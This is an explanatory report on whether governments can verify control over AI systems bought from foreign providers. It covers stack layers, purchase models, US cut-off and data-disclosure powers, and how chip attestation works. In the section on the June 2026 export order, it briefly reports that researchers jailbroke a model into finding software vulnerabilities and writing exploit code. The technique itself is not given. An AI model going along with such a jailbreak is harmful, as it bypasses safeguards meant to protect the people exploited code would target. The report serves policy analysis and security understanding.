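# Verifying state control over AI systems supplied by a foreign provider

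## What governments buy as sovereign AI, and what controlling it would mean

Sovereign AI refers to AI systems that a state can run and govern without permission from another state or a company, or that a vendor sells to it on that claim. Governments want such systems to protect sensitive records from foreign access, avoid losing services they rely on, give domestic firms a share of the revenue, and get models that handle their own languages well. Nvidia, the American company that designs most high-performance AI chips, did much to spread the term. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Paris audience in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026), a survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), puts Nvidia's reported income from such projects at roughly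 $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue.

Many projects called sovereign AI are at least partly foreign. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by Pablo Chavez, Vivek Chilukuri and Ruby Scanlon, tracks 184 government-backed projects. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, updated it in August 2026. More than three-fifths of the projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those include an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% after April, though these projects may still run on American chips.

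A government that buys such a system therefore usually deals with a provider, the foreign company that supplies some or all of it, and indirectly with a supplier state, whose law the provider must obey. The government needs some way to check the seller's claim that the government controls the system.

### The layers of an AI system

An AI system's stack is everything the system depends on. The bottom layer consists of a building, electricity, cooling and network cables, which often come from the buyer's own country. In Ecuador, for instance, the telecom operator Telconet houses the Nvidia equipment.

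Nvidia supplies the processors for 45% of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks, and its main rivals there, AMD, Intel and Cerebras, are also American. These companies depend on foreign suppliers themselves, since TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced designs, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. HPE, Dell, Supermicro and the Chinese firm Lenovo build servers around the chips, and Cisco provides networking equipment. The chips and servers contain firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware and runs underneath all other software. The manufacturer usually writes it, and few buyers see its source code.

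The next layer above the firmware is the software that divides the machines among users and jobs. A company that rents out computing this way is called a cloud provider, and the largest Western ones are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google.

The model itself is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, and a computer answers a question by combining them with the user's words in a long series of multiplications and additions. Whoever holds the weights in readable form can run the model and change it. Understanding it is harder, because the file contains billions of numbers and no written rules. Of the 25 national model projects in the index that disclose what they started from, 14 used Llama, from the American company Meta. Models from the French company Mistral, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba were the next most used.

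Applications form the top layer, and local firms write many of them. Support staff at every layer hold the administrator passwords, install updates and take calls when the system fails.

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a Brookings Institution report (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), argues that applications are where most countries can realistically exercise sovereignty, because a few very rich companies dominate advanced chips and leading models. That is plausible as advice on where to invest, but controlling an application also requires control of the layers beneath it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points out that losing control at one layer limits control at the layers above it, however sound those layers are. For example, a ministry that wrote all of its application's code can still depend on whoever is able to change the firmware.

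### Five forms of purchase

Meinhardt and colleagues reviewed the flagship sovereignty offers of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI as of June 2026 and, more selectively, those of smaller firms around the world. They relied mainly on the companies' own announcements, so their review is a good record of what is on sale but weak evidence of how the products behave. The offers, together with models that anyone can download, fall into roughly five forms of purchase.

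A government has the least control when it buys access to a model over the internet. The provider keeps the weights on machines it controls, and the government sends questions and receives answers. OpenAI sells to governments through OpenAI for Countries, which had 18 initiatives under way in June 2026. It adapts ChatGPT to local languages and public services, and it offers to store and process the data of customers in Europe and Asia within their region. About half the initiatives also involve data centres that would run OpenAI's models inside the country. The government still cannot inspect or modify the underlying model, and OpenAI has said that it does not aim to give countries models of their own. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a decision guide for governments, a vendor in this position can, among other things, alter the system's performance or suspend the service without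 warning.

AWS European Sovereign Cloud is a provider-run sovereign region, meaning a separate set of data centres for customers in one jurisdiction. AWS has separated it physically and logically from its global network, and only staff resident in the EU operate it. AWS owns all of it through German subsidiaries, so Meinhardt and colleagues judge that it offers narrower protection against foreign legal claims than a locally owned cloud.

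In France, a buyer can choose a locally owned cloud provider. The French defence and technology group Thales holds the majority of S3NS, which runs a cloud on Google's technology. Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, runs one on Microsoft's. Both companies designed their services around SecNumCloud, France's strictest qualification for cloud security. In each case, a French company manages administrative access under French law, but the software and its improvements still come from Google or Microsoft.

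The disconnected version of Google Distributed Cloud is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to Google or any other outside system. It runs on machines on the customer's premises, and local staff with security clearance manage it. The customers are mostly defence and intelligence bodies, so little about these systems is public. One known case is in Malaysia, where the local company DNeX is the operator. The system appeals to customers as protection against a cut-off, often called a kill switch in the press, in which the supplier withdraws access, licences, updates or support. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how complete the separation is, and concern that many European defence agencies remain exposed because they are deeply integrated with American suppliers.

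In the remaining form, the state downloads a model's published weights and runs them on its own machines, without using the provider's service. Llama is the usual choice. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports experiments in which AI-based public services worked on the operator's own premises with modest computing power and money. The largest models need much more. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends serving it on at least 64 AI processors. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude that a state needs both the weights and the machines to run them to have an independent fallback.

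Many purchases combine these forms. Nvidia sells "AI factories", which are predesigned data centres with chips, networking and software, and it had led or supported them in 25 countries by June 2026. It also offers open-weight models to run on them. Some providers are Chinese. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Zhipu AI markets "sovereign LLM infrastructure" to foreign governments, with Chinese models on hardware at the customer's site.

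Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the American offers "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence". They acknowledge real gains, as records stay in the country and some local developers get access to powerful chips for the first time. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS have all funded HAI, and one of the four authors, James Landay, is a consultant to Google. Since the conclusion doesn't flatter those companies, the funding is little reason to doubt it.

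### Why states buy abroad anyway

Almost no government can avoid all this by building everything itself, at least at the frontier, where the most capable models are. The United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run such models, and they produced all fifty of the top-ranked ones. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a 100,000-processor cluster, the standard size for frontier training in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. By comparison, Isambard-AI, the main supercomputer in Britain's public AI capacity, draws about five megawatts.

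The cost of reproducing an older AI model falls quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that by 2026 less than ten million dollars was enough to reproduce a 2023 model whose original training had cost several times as much. A determined state could therefore afford to build a model a few years old. Such a model may be good enough to sort documents or read security logs, but it may not be able to defend a power grid against attackers who have the latest models.

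CSET observes that for countries behind the frontier, the wish to adopt AI quickly can outweigh the wish for sovereignty. Nvidia advertises that some AI factories can be running in 90 days. Choosing speed is defensible for a government whose hospitals or tax offices could use the technology now.

Tanner and colleagues use facts like these to argue for "managed interdependence". They say that full independence is out of reach for almost every country and that attempting it risks duplicated or stranded investment. They recommend that a state map its dependencies layer by layer, spread them over several suppliers and partners, and insist on technical standards that let it switch between them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* frames the same problem as a trade-off between domestic control, access to the best systems and coherent policy, and argues that no state can maximise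 all three at once. An article on the World Economic Forum's page *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) goes much further, claiming that control over AI development was always an illusion and would be the inferior option even if it were possible.

Some of this advice comes from institutions with an interest in the answer. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC are donors to Brookings, which states that donations do not influence its findings. But Woodward and Rogoyski, who had no outside funding, reach much the same position by adding up the costs, so the case for managed dependence does not seem to rely on industry funding. The claim that control is undesirable in itself is much weaker. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny access to it. Europe paid for its own satellite navigation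 system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance, because no assurance from Washington was ever fully credible. A state may sensibly accept a dependence of that kind, but it has to know the dependence exists in order to manage it.

### What control consists of

Ownership of AI infrastructure is a poor guide to who controls it. Under a 2024 partnership between Microsoft and G42, the United Arab Emirates' leading state-aligned AI company, the Emirati side owns the physical infrastructure and Microsoft has operational control. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns ownership, jurisdiction and formal access, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to observe, decide, validate and act.

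It helps to break control down further, into things a buyer either can or cannot do. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, offer one such breakdown for armed forces that use commercial models. They define decision sovereignty as a state's authority over six elements:

- policy: which outputs may inform which actions
- routing: how tasks pass among models, fallbacks and reviewers
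- version: when a model changes, and whether the state can go back
- constraint: what the system refuses, and when it escalates a case
- audit: logs, provenance and the means of review
- action: final approval of what the system recommends

The paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and promotes the design it proposes. It is still useful as a checklist. The table lists it alongside five abilities that matter to any public buyer.

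| Ability | What the state can do | Nearest element in Wei and Shu |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the system running | Continue if the provider withdraws access, licences, updates or support | None in the list |
| Keep others out of the data | Stop the provider and the supplier state from reading what goes in and comes out | None in the list |
| Decide when it changes | Accept, delay, refuse or reverse an update | Version |
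| Inspect it | Establish what is installed and reconstruct what it did | Audit |
| Replace it | Move the work to another supplier or to its own system | Routing, and part of version |

A buyer can have one of these abilities but lack the next. For example, Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud lets customers keep their encryption keys, the secret numbers used to scramble and unscramble data, outside Microsoft's systems. A ministry that withdraws its key makes its stored files unreadable to Microsoft. This helps keep the files secret, but it doesn't keep the service running if Microsoft switches it off. It also matters who runs the key system. *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) warns that governments can easily record a national key infrastructure as a sovereign asset even when a foreign vendor built and operates it.

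If a buyer has a model's open weights, nobody can take the file back or alter it remotely, but the buyer may have little idea why the model answers as it does. Switching suppliers can also be difficult, even when everything else goes well. Meinhardt and colleagues note that a country that has built on Nvidia's chips would have to rewrite a lot of code to move to AMD or Intel.

The two empty cells reflect Wei and Shu's focus on military decisions more than infrastructure. They do treat withdrawal of service as a threat, and propose testing whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws, or fails certification. Their other three elements, policy, action and constraint, add something the five abilities leave out. The state largely controls policy and action whoever made the model, since a ministry can always require an official's signature before anything happens.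 Constraint is harder for the state to control, because the provider can build refusals into the model or into filters around it. Wei and Shu wrote after a public dispute in 2026 between the American developer Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over limits on military use, and they point out that an official may formally make every decision while the supplier determines which options the official sees. Ordinary commercial choices about updates and terms of use are enough to give the supplier this influence, even without bad intentions.

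### Promises, evidence and verification

When a buyer asks which of these abilities it has, much of what a provider offers is a promise. Microsoft and AWS have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of EU data protection law. Meinhardt and colleagues take these commitments as an implicit admission that the technical controls leave the services within reach of American law. Such promises are useful because they can give the buyer a claim for damages, but the buyer cannot test them in advance.

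Evidence is anything that makes a claim more or less likely to be true, such as an auditor's certificate, a log, or a score under a scheme like the European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework. Its value depends on who produced it and whether the buyer would have noticed if it were false. Wei and Shu call it audit asymmetry when the operator can see key behaviour only through the provider's own documents or a closed interface.

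To verify a claim, the buyer or someone it has chosen must carry out a check that would give a different result if the claim were false. One such check is to disconnect the system from the provider and see whether it still works. Another is to compare files by cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and with a sound method nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. If the state's copy of a model and a trusted reference copy have the same hash, they are the same model.

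To digitally sign a file, its maker combines the file's hash with a private key that only the maker holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key approved that exact file. A valid signature on firmware does not show that the firmware is harmless.

Each such check covers only the time at which it is made. A matching hash on Monday shows which file was on the disk that day, but the provider may send an update on Tuesday. Later conduct depends on decisions that people may not have made yet. OpenAI chose to shelve its Stargate UK data-centre project, and an American export order led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models worldwide in June 2026. No earlier inspection of the service could have revealed that the order was coming. A buyer can only forecast future conduct, using the provider's incentives and record and the law of the supplier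 state. Checks on the present can make a wrong forecast less harmful, as when a ministry has already run its system for a month with the network cable unplugged.

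## Foreign legal orders to cut off service or hand over data

A provider may have to obey its own government even if it intends to keep every promise it makes. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, distinguishes two powers that the US government holds over the foreign customers of American companies. One is the power to cut a customer off, which rests on sanctions and export controls. The other is compelled disclosure, the power to make a provider hand over data it can reach, whatever country the data is stored in. Chavez wrote partly in reply to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, who had conflated the two when she presented new legislation in June 2026.

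It is useful for a buyer to distinguish the power to cut off service from the power to obtain data, because a safeguard against one may do nothing against the other. For example, encryption with keys the customer holds may protect data from a disclosure order but do nothing to prevent a cutoff.

### How a cut-off order reaches the customer

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the US Treasury Department can sanction a person or organisation, which makes it illegal for American companies to keep doing business with them. A cloud provider must therefore close their accounts. If a ministry that is not itself sanctioned employs a sanctioned official, the provider would break the law by serving that official through the ministry's otherwise lawful account.

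Export controls usually apply to specific technologies. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the US Commerce Department can require a licence to supply an American product to certain destinations, for certain uses, or to certain categories of user, including categories defined by nationality. A provider without the required licence must withhold the product.

A threat to cut off service can sometimes do harm even if it is never carried out. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for the Swiss bank MBaer, which would have cut it off from dollars. The Treasury never finalised the measure, but Chavez recounts that MBaer went into liquidation the day after the proposal. The bank was already fighting a Swiss order that revoked its licence, so the proposal was probably not the only cause.

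### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them, for thousands of hours in total.

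At 5:21pm Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put both models under export controls for every location outside the United States and for all foreign persons. His letter gave no details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's same-day *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards.

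The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees, so Anthropic could not have complied just by blocking connections from abroad. It would have needed to know every user's nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models running. Chavez calls this the first time the US government had used export controls to pull a working AI model off the market.

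A report by researchers at Amazon prompted the order. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. This account comes from Anthropic, which is a party to the dispute. Whether the concern was justified made little difference to foreign customers, because the order was binding either way.

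Washington also decided who got access back first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 stayed blocked. On the same day OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved.

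On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls, lifting the licence requirement for any "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, according to his announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A re-export sends an American item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within the same foreign country. Under the controls, a European sovereign cloud company hosting the models for European clients would therefore probably have needed a licence too.

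Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the US government early access to its most powerful future models and their safeguards. Foreign customers' own governments had no formal power to refuse the changes to the service.

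Allied governments mostly responded by asking to regain access. According to Chavez, leaders of some G7 countries reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" channel that would restore access for vetted allies and firms, and EU officials later made a similar request. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. They recommend that states negotiate guarantees of access in advance.

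### The prosecutor's email account

In early 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. On 28 May Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. These statements could all be true, but they do not establish who disconnected Khan or why.

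The British government, a large Microsoft customer, did not press the point and relied on the company's own account of its conduct. In June 2025, the government was asked in Parliament what the case implied for its own use of Microsoft products. The technology department replied that Microsoft had "strongly denied" the action and that further comment would be inappropriate (Parallel Parliament, *Microsoft*, 2025).

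On 10 February 2026 Hugh Milward, Microsoft's vice-president of corporate affairs in the UK, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that disconnecting Khan was the ICC's decision, "not Microsoft's" (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He compared the court to Parliament, whose own digital service controls its members' email. Microsoft later corrected this testimony as inaccurate. According to Chavez, the correction followed reporting which indicated that the company had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely. Microsoft apologised to the committee but maintained that it had never suspended services to the court, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

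If that reporting is right, the court disconnected its own prosecutor under an ultimatum. For a buyer, it then makes little practical difference whether the provider cuts off a user or the customer does so under threat. The case also suggests an easy precaution, asking a provider's other customers what happened to them.

Guillou, a sanctioned ICC judge, was also affected. At a French parliamentary hearing in May 2026, Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, public affairs director of Google Cloud, confirmed that Guillou could not open a Gmail account, even as a private individual (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Geraud de Lescazes added that Google lets any user retrieve their data and warns them beforehand if the law allows it.

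### How a disclosure order reaches the data

The CLOUD Act governs demands in criminal cases. To obtain the content of a customer's files, American investigators need a warrant, and a judge must find reasonable grounds to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime under US jurisdiction. They serve the warrant on the provider, which must produce any of the data in its possession, custody or control, wherever it is stored. Richard (2025), in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate's law committee, adds that the act also reaches data held by American companies' foreign subsidiaries and by non-American companies that have American customers. The provider can contest the warrant or ask the investigators to go to the customer instead. If it loses, it must hand over the data, and a secrecy order may prevent it from ever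 telling the customer.

Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's demand for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A provider that receives a warrant not covered by such an agreement may have to violate either EU law or the law of the country that issued the warrant.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the US government compel a provider to help it secretly surveil non-Americans abroad for intelligence purposes, without an individual warrant. The authority lapsed in June 2026 while Congress was disputing its renewal, although Chavez notes that collection under existing certifications continues into 2027. American agencies can also tap foreign networks under Executive Order 12333 without involving a provider, so no provider can warn anyone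 about it.

Other supplier states have comparable laws. China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies and citizens to assist the intelligence services, and it authorises those services to work inside and outside the country. Richard also lists India's 2023 data protection act. Switching from an American provider to a Chinese one changes which government can issue the order.

On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's director of public and legal affairs in France, testified under oath before a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. Asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent, he answered, "No, I cannot guarantee" it, according to All About Industries' translation. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that the question concerned data Microsoft receives through UGAP, the purchasing body that serves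 schools and town halls. Carniaux was describing a legal duty and did not admit to any transfer. Microsoft says it has never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority.

At the May 2026 hearing, where the witnesses were also under oath, the rapporteur Cyrielle Chatelain asked all three big American cloud companies for a yes or no on whether they must hand over data if a judge upholds the demand after every appeal. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, replied that Microsoft contests such demands in court and often has no technical means of meeting them. Arnaud David of AWS said that the situation had never arisen. Geraud de Lescazes said that Google obeys the courts of the countries where it operates. Chatelain told Microsoft and AWS that she took their failure to answer as a yes, which is also the natural reading of the statute.

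Known disclosures are rare. De Bilbao mentioned one case in three years involving a private company and none involving public administrations. Chavez notes that Microsoft's transparency report for the second half of 2025 shows that Microsoft handed over content from a European enterprise customer.

### What a buyer can check about the remedies

A buyer can read the contract clauses before signing and see which events they cover. AWS promises customers of its European Sovereign Cloud twelve months' notice before it ends all or part of the service. This is valuable protection if AWS decides to leave the market for commercial reasons. But a sanctions order overrides any contract that conflicts with it, and the June directive gave Anthropic no notice period to pass on to its customers.

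**Pledges to litigate.** Microsoft has promised to contest any suspension of its European services, and Milward told British MPs that the company would also defend government customers in American courts. Court records give a buyer some evidence of whether a company keeps such promises. Google took a dispute over sealed orders for business customers' data to a federal appeals court, and de Bilbao said that Microsoft had won a case over a FISA order. Both disputes concerned disclosure, which a company may be able to contest before it hands anything over, so they are weaker evidence of how a company would respond to a cut-off that takes effect within hours. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June directive but complied with it on the same day.

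Code escrow means leaving a copy of the software where someone else can use it if the supplier stops providing it. Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use. AWS holds a replica of the source code inside its European cloud. Google has promised customers access to its code if it interrupts the service. Geraud de Lescazes conceded, however, that customers would need engineers to use the code and that it would not be simple.

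Escrow is the easiest of these promises to test in advance. The buyer can ask how old the copy is, which partner has the legal right to open it, and whether that partner has ever built a working service from it. A copy the partner already holds is worth more than a promise to deliver one later, because the order that stops the service might also forbid the delivery. In June, customers lost a model, and even a perfect copy of a cloud's code would not have replaced it.

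**Separate European subsidiaries.** Company records can show who owns a subsidiary and who sits on its board, but not whether the American parent can obtain the data, which is what matters under the CLOUD Act. David argued that AWS staff cannot read customers' data on its servers, and that the law requires a company to produce only what it can technically reach. If he is right, the protection comes from the engineering, which the buyer has to check. The French partnerships go further in separating ownership. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS, with no vote or veto, and Microsoft told the inquiry that it has no shareholding in Bleu.

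**Transparency reports** are the only item here that gives evidence of what has already happened. They are informative about ordinary criminal demands, and a buyer can compare them from year to year. American law lets companies report national security demands only in broad ranges and after a delay. Geraud de Lescazes described Google's range as 0 to 500 and said that its French staff knew nothing more precise. A company that had received no orders could publish the same range as one that had received 400. The reports count sealed orders but do not describe them, so a ministry cannot tell whether any concerned its own files.

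David told the inquiry that AWS's reports include secret demands, and that AWS has never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the hearing, did not see how a company could publish an exact count when some of the demands were secret. Latombe has gone to court to overturn the EU's arrangement for data transfers to the United States, so he is not neutral. His doubt is still reasonable, but it does not show that David was wrong.

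If a provider is under a secrecy order, outsiders cannot tell whether it has disclosed data. The service runs as usual, the provider's local staff may know nothing, and anyone who does know is forbidden to say so. A cut-off, by contrast, is obvious when it happens. The buyer's main defence against secret disclosure is to limit what the provider can read, for example by holding the encryption keys itself.

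### Assurances from the supplier state

Chavez concludes that company promises can slow a cut-off, make it harder to hide and give a partner grounds to challenge it, but cannot prevent it. The powers belong to the US government, so only that government can limit them.

The American government has limited its own access to foreign data before. After the *New York Times* revealed in 2006 that the Treasury was drawing European records from the bank-messaging network SWIFT, allied governments obtained European oversight of each request. Executive Order 14086 later restricted surveillance of foreigners and set up a court to review complaints. The precedents for limiting cut-offs of service are weaker. Washington let Kaspersky's American customers receive updates for a time after it banned the Russian company's software, and it licensed the Chinese company Huawei to keep existing networks running,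 but both measures were discretionary.

The closest the United States has come to a promise about AI is with the United Arab Emirates. Under a partnership between the two governments, the Trump administration has assured the Emirates of continued access to American chips as long as they keep to agreed security terms. Officials called the assurance "ironclad" in spring 2026. It covers the supply of chips and is not law. Chavez describes it as an assurance to a favoured buyer, but he thinks it has some value because breaking a public and repeated promise without a compelling reason would do the United States some harm.

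He would extend the idea to other allies through the American AI Exports Program, in which the US government gives diplomatic and financial support to selected export packages. Each deal would bind the government as well as the company. Washington could cut off a trusted partner only for listed reasons, such as evading sanctions, diverting technology to banned users or stealing model weights. It would normally give notice and time to fix the problem, and AI systems behind essential public services would keep running. Investigators who wanted a foreign government's data would ask that government first, as the Justice Department's 2017 guidance already recommends. In time, Congress would put the terms into statute.

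Under Chavez's scheme, officials would probably have used the emergency track to issue the June order without notice, because they believed they faced an urgent cybersecurity danger. His rules might still have narrowed the order, because the government would have had to justify barring every foreign national at once. The greater weakness, which Chavez himself identifies, is that the government's powers are in permanent statutes, while most of the restraints are in executive orders and programmes that the next president can cancel. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order on his first day back in office. Until Congress acts, a foreign buyer can watch whether Washington honours an assurance but cannot enforce it.

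### The European case for ownership

Many European lawmakers instead favor buying from companies that the American government cannot command. Richard reports that ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, considers encryption and similar techniques insufficient, notably because customers usually keep the keys in the cloud as well. She concludes that only a provider outside the reach of foreign law offers a serious guarantee. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2026, would include ownership and control among the criteria for its higher assurance levels. Some buyers have already turned to European providers, including France's national health data platform, the Health Data Hub, which chose the French cloud company Scaleway in 2026.

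Services with France's SecNumCloud qualification, which includes protection from foreign law, cost about 25% to 40% more than unqualified ones from the same provider, according to French state auditors cited by Richard. Her committee therefore narrowed a bill that would have required such protection for all public data. The committee limited the requirement to sensitive data, exempted towns with fewer than 30,000 inhabitants, and postponed the start to 2030.

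Chavez replies that ownership gives only limited protection against orders to cut off service or hand over data. He is largely right about cut-off, because a European-owned cloud may still run on American chips, software and models, and the June controls extended to re-exports and to transfers within foreign countries. But he understates the protection against disclosure. If no company under American jurisdiction can reach the data, a CLOUD Act warrant cannot compel anyone to hand it over, although American agencies can still try to intercept it. Ownership is also useful because a buyer can check much of it before signing, whereas the buyer can check little about whether a provider would fight an order in court or a future president would refrain from issuing one.

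Chavez argues that the EU's higher levels would amount to industrial policy if American services still could not qualify for them under binding US assurances. That criticism would be fair once the assurances were in statute. But as long as a president can withdraw them overnight, a European government has a security reason to give them less weight.

Foreign legal orders affect hardware that a buyer already owns differently from a service it rents. Revoking an export licence can stop future chip shipments and updates, but it does not by itself switch off a processor in a European data centre. Whether anyone other than the owner could switch it off depends on what the manufacturer built into the chip and its firmware.

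## What attestation proves about chips and firmware

Owners usually rely on attestation to check what firmware a processor is running, because tampered firmware could return a false answer to a direct query. The device produces a signed report of the firmware and software it has loaded, and the owner compares the report with a list of approved versions. This works well against an outsider who has altered the machine, but much less well against the manufacturer, which usually writes the firmware, installs the signing key and publishes the list.

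### How a chip reports what it has loaded

Attestation begins in the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip its own private key, stored in circuitry that ordinary software is not supposed to be able to read. The manufacturer also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.

When the chip powers on, it first runs a small program built permanently into the silicon. This program and the key form the root of trust. Every later check relies on them, and no other part of the chip checks them. Before starting the next piece of software, the program computes its hash, which engineers call a measurement. That piece then measures the one after it, and so on up the stack. Each piece must be measured before it runs, because malicious software that ran first could falsify its own hash.

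Many devices combine the measurements into one running record, using the rule

new record = H(old record, measurement)

where H is a hash function. Software can add to the record but cannot overwrite it, and only a restart sets it back to zero.

Suppose a processor loads a bootloader, then its main firmware, then a driver. The hashes below are invented and have four characters; real ones usually have 64 or 96. The right-hand column shows the case where someone has altered the main firmware.

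| Stage | Approved software | Altered main firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Power on | record = 0000 | record = 0000 |
| Bootloader | H(0000, 7c1e) = a94f | H(0000, 7c1e) = a94f |
| Main firmware | H(a94f, 52d0) = 3b86 | H(a94f, 0f3a) = 68e2 |
| Driver | H(3b86, e417) = c05d | H(68e2, e417) = 1d79 |

The driver is the same in both columns, but the final records differ because each record depends on everything before it. To hide the change, the altered firmware would have to find an input that takes the record from 68e2 back to 3b86, and a sound hash function makes that infeasible in practice.

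The checker now sends the chip a random number it has never used before, say 91fa. The chip signs the record and the random number together and sends back the signed report. The checker confirms that the signature matches the chip's certificate, that the number is 91fa, and that the record is c05d, the value the checker calculates from the approved hashes. Without the random number, a compromised machine could send a report from before it was compromised.

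The random number shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements may be much older, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), the internet standards community's general description of attestation. If measurements are made only at startup, a server that started in March and answers in June reports what it loaded in March, even if an attacker has since changed the running software in memory.

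A report also covers only the parts that contributed to it. An AI server contains several processors, network cards and a management controller that can switch the machine on and off remotely. Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device and note that its trustworthiness depends on all its parts. A buyer who collects reports only from the AI processors learns nothing about the management controller.

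### The manufacturer's roles

RFC 9334 divides the work into roles, which makes it easier to see how much of it the foreign supplier does.

| Role | Task | Who usually fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Measures the software and signs the report | The chip, using the manufacturer's startup code and key |
| Endorser | Vouches for the chip's key and measuring code | The manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved hashes | The manufacturer |
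| Verifier | Checks the report | The buyer, or an online service of the manufacturer |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The buyer |

Birkholz and colleagues describe both the endorser and the reference value provider as "typically a manufacturer". If a manufacturer put a remote shutdown function into its official firmware, the approved hash would be the hash of that firmware, and every chip running it would pass. A valid report therefore shows that the manufacturer's firmware is loaded, but neither the report nor a valid signature shows that the firmware is harmless.

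The manufacturer can also forge reports. Some manufacturers generate the private key outside the chip and copy it in, so anyone who keeps a copy can sign reports without the chip. Generating the key inside the chip prevents this, but the manufacturer could still certify a public key whose private key someone else holds. A buyer cannot tell from the report whether either has happened. A manufacturer caught forging reports would lose customers everywhere, so a buyer has more reason to worry about an intelligence service that steals the keys or gets the company's help.

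Buyers can take over some of these roles. RFC 9334 describes owners who act as endorser for their own devices, or who load each device's key directly into the verifier. A ministry that records every chip's public key on delivery will notice if someone later swaps a chip. If it also records the hashes of the firmware it accepted, it can compare them with the hashes in later reports to check whether the machine is still running that version. The comparison doesn't show that the original firmware was good.

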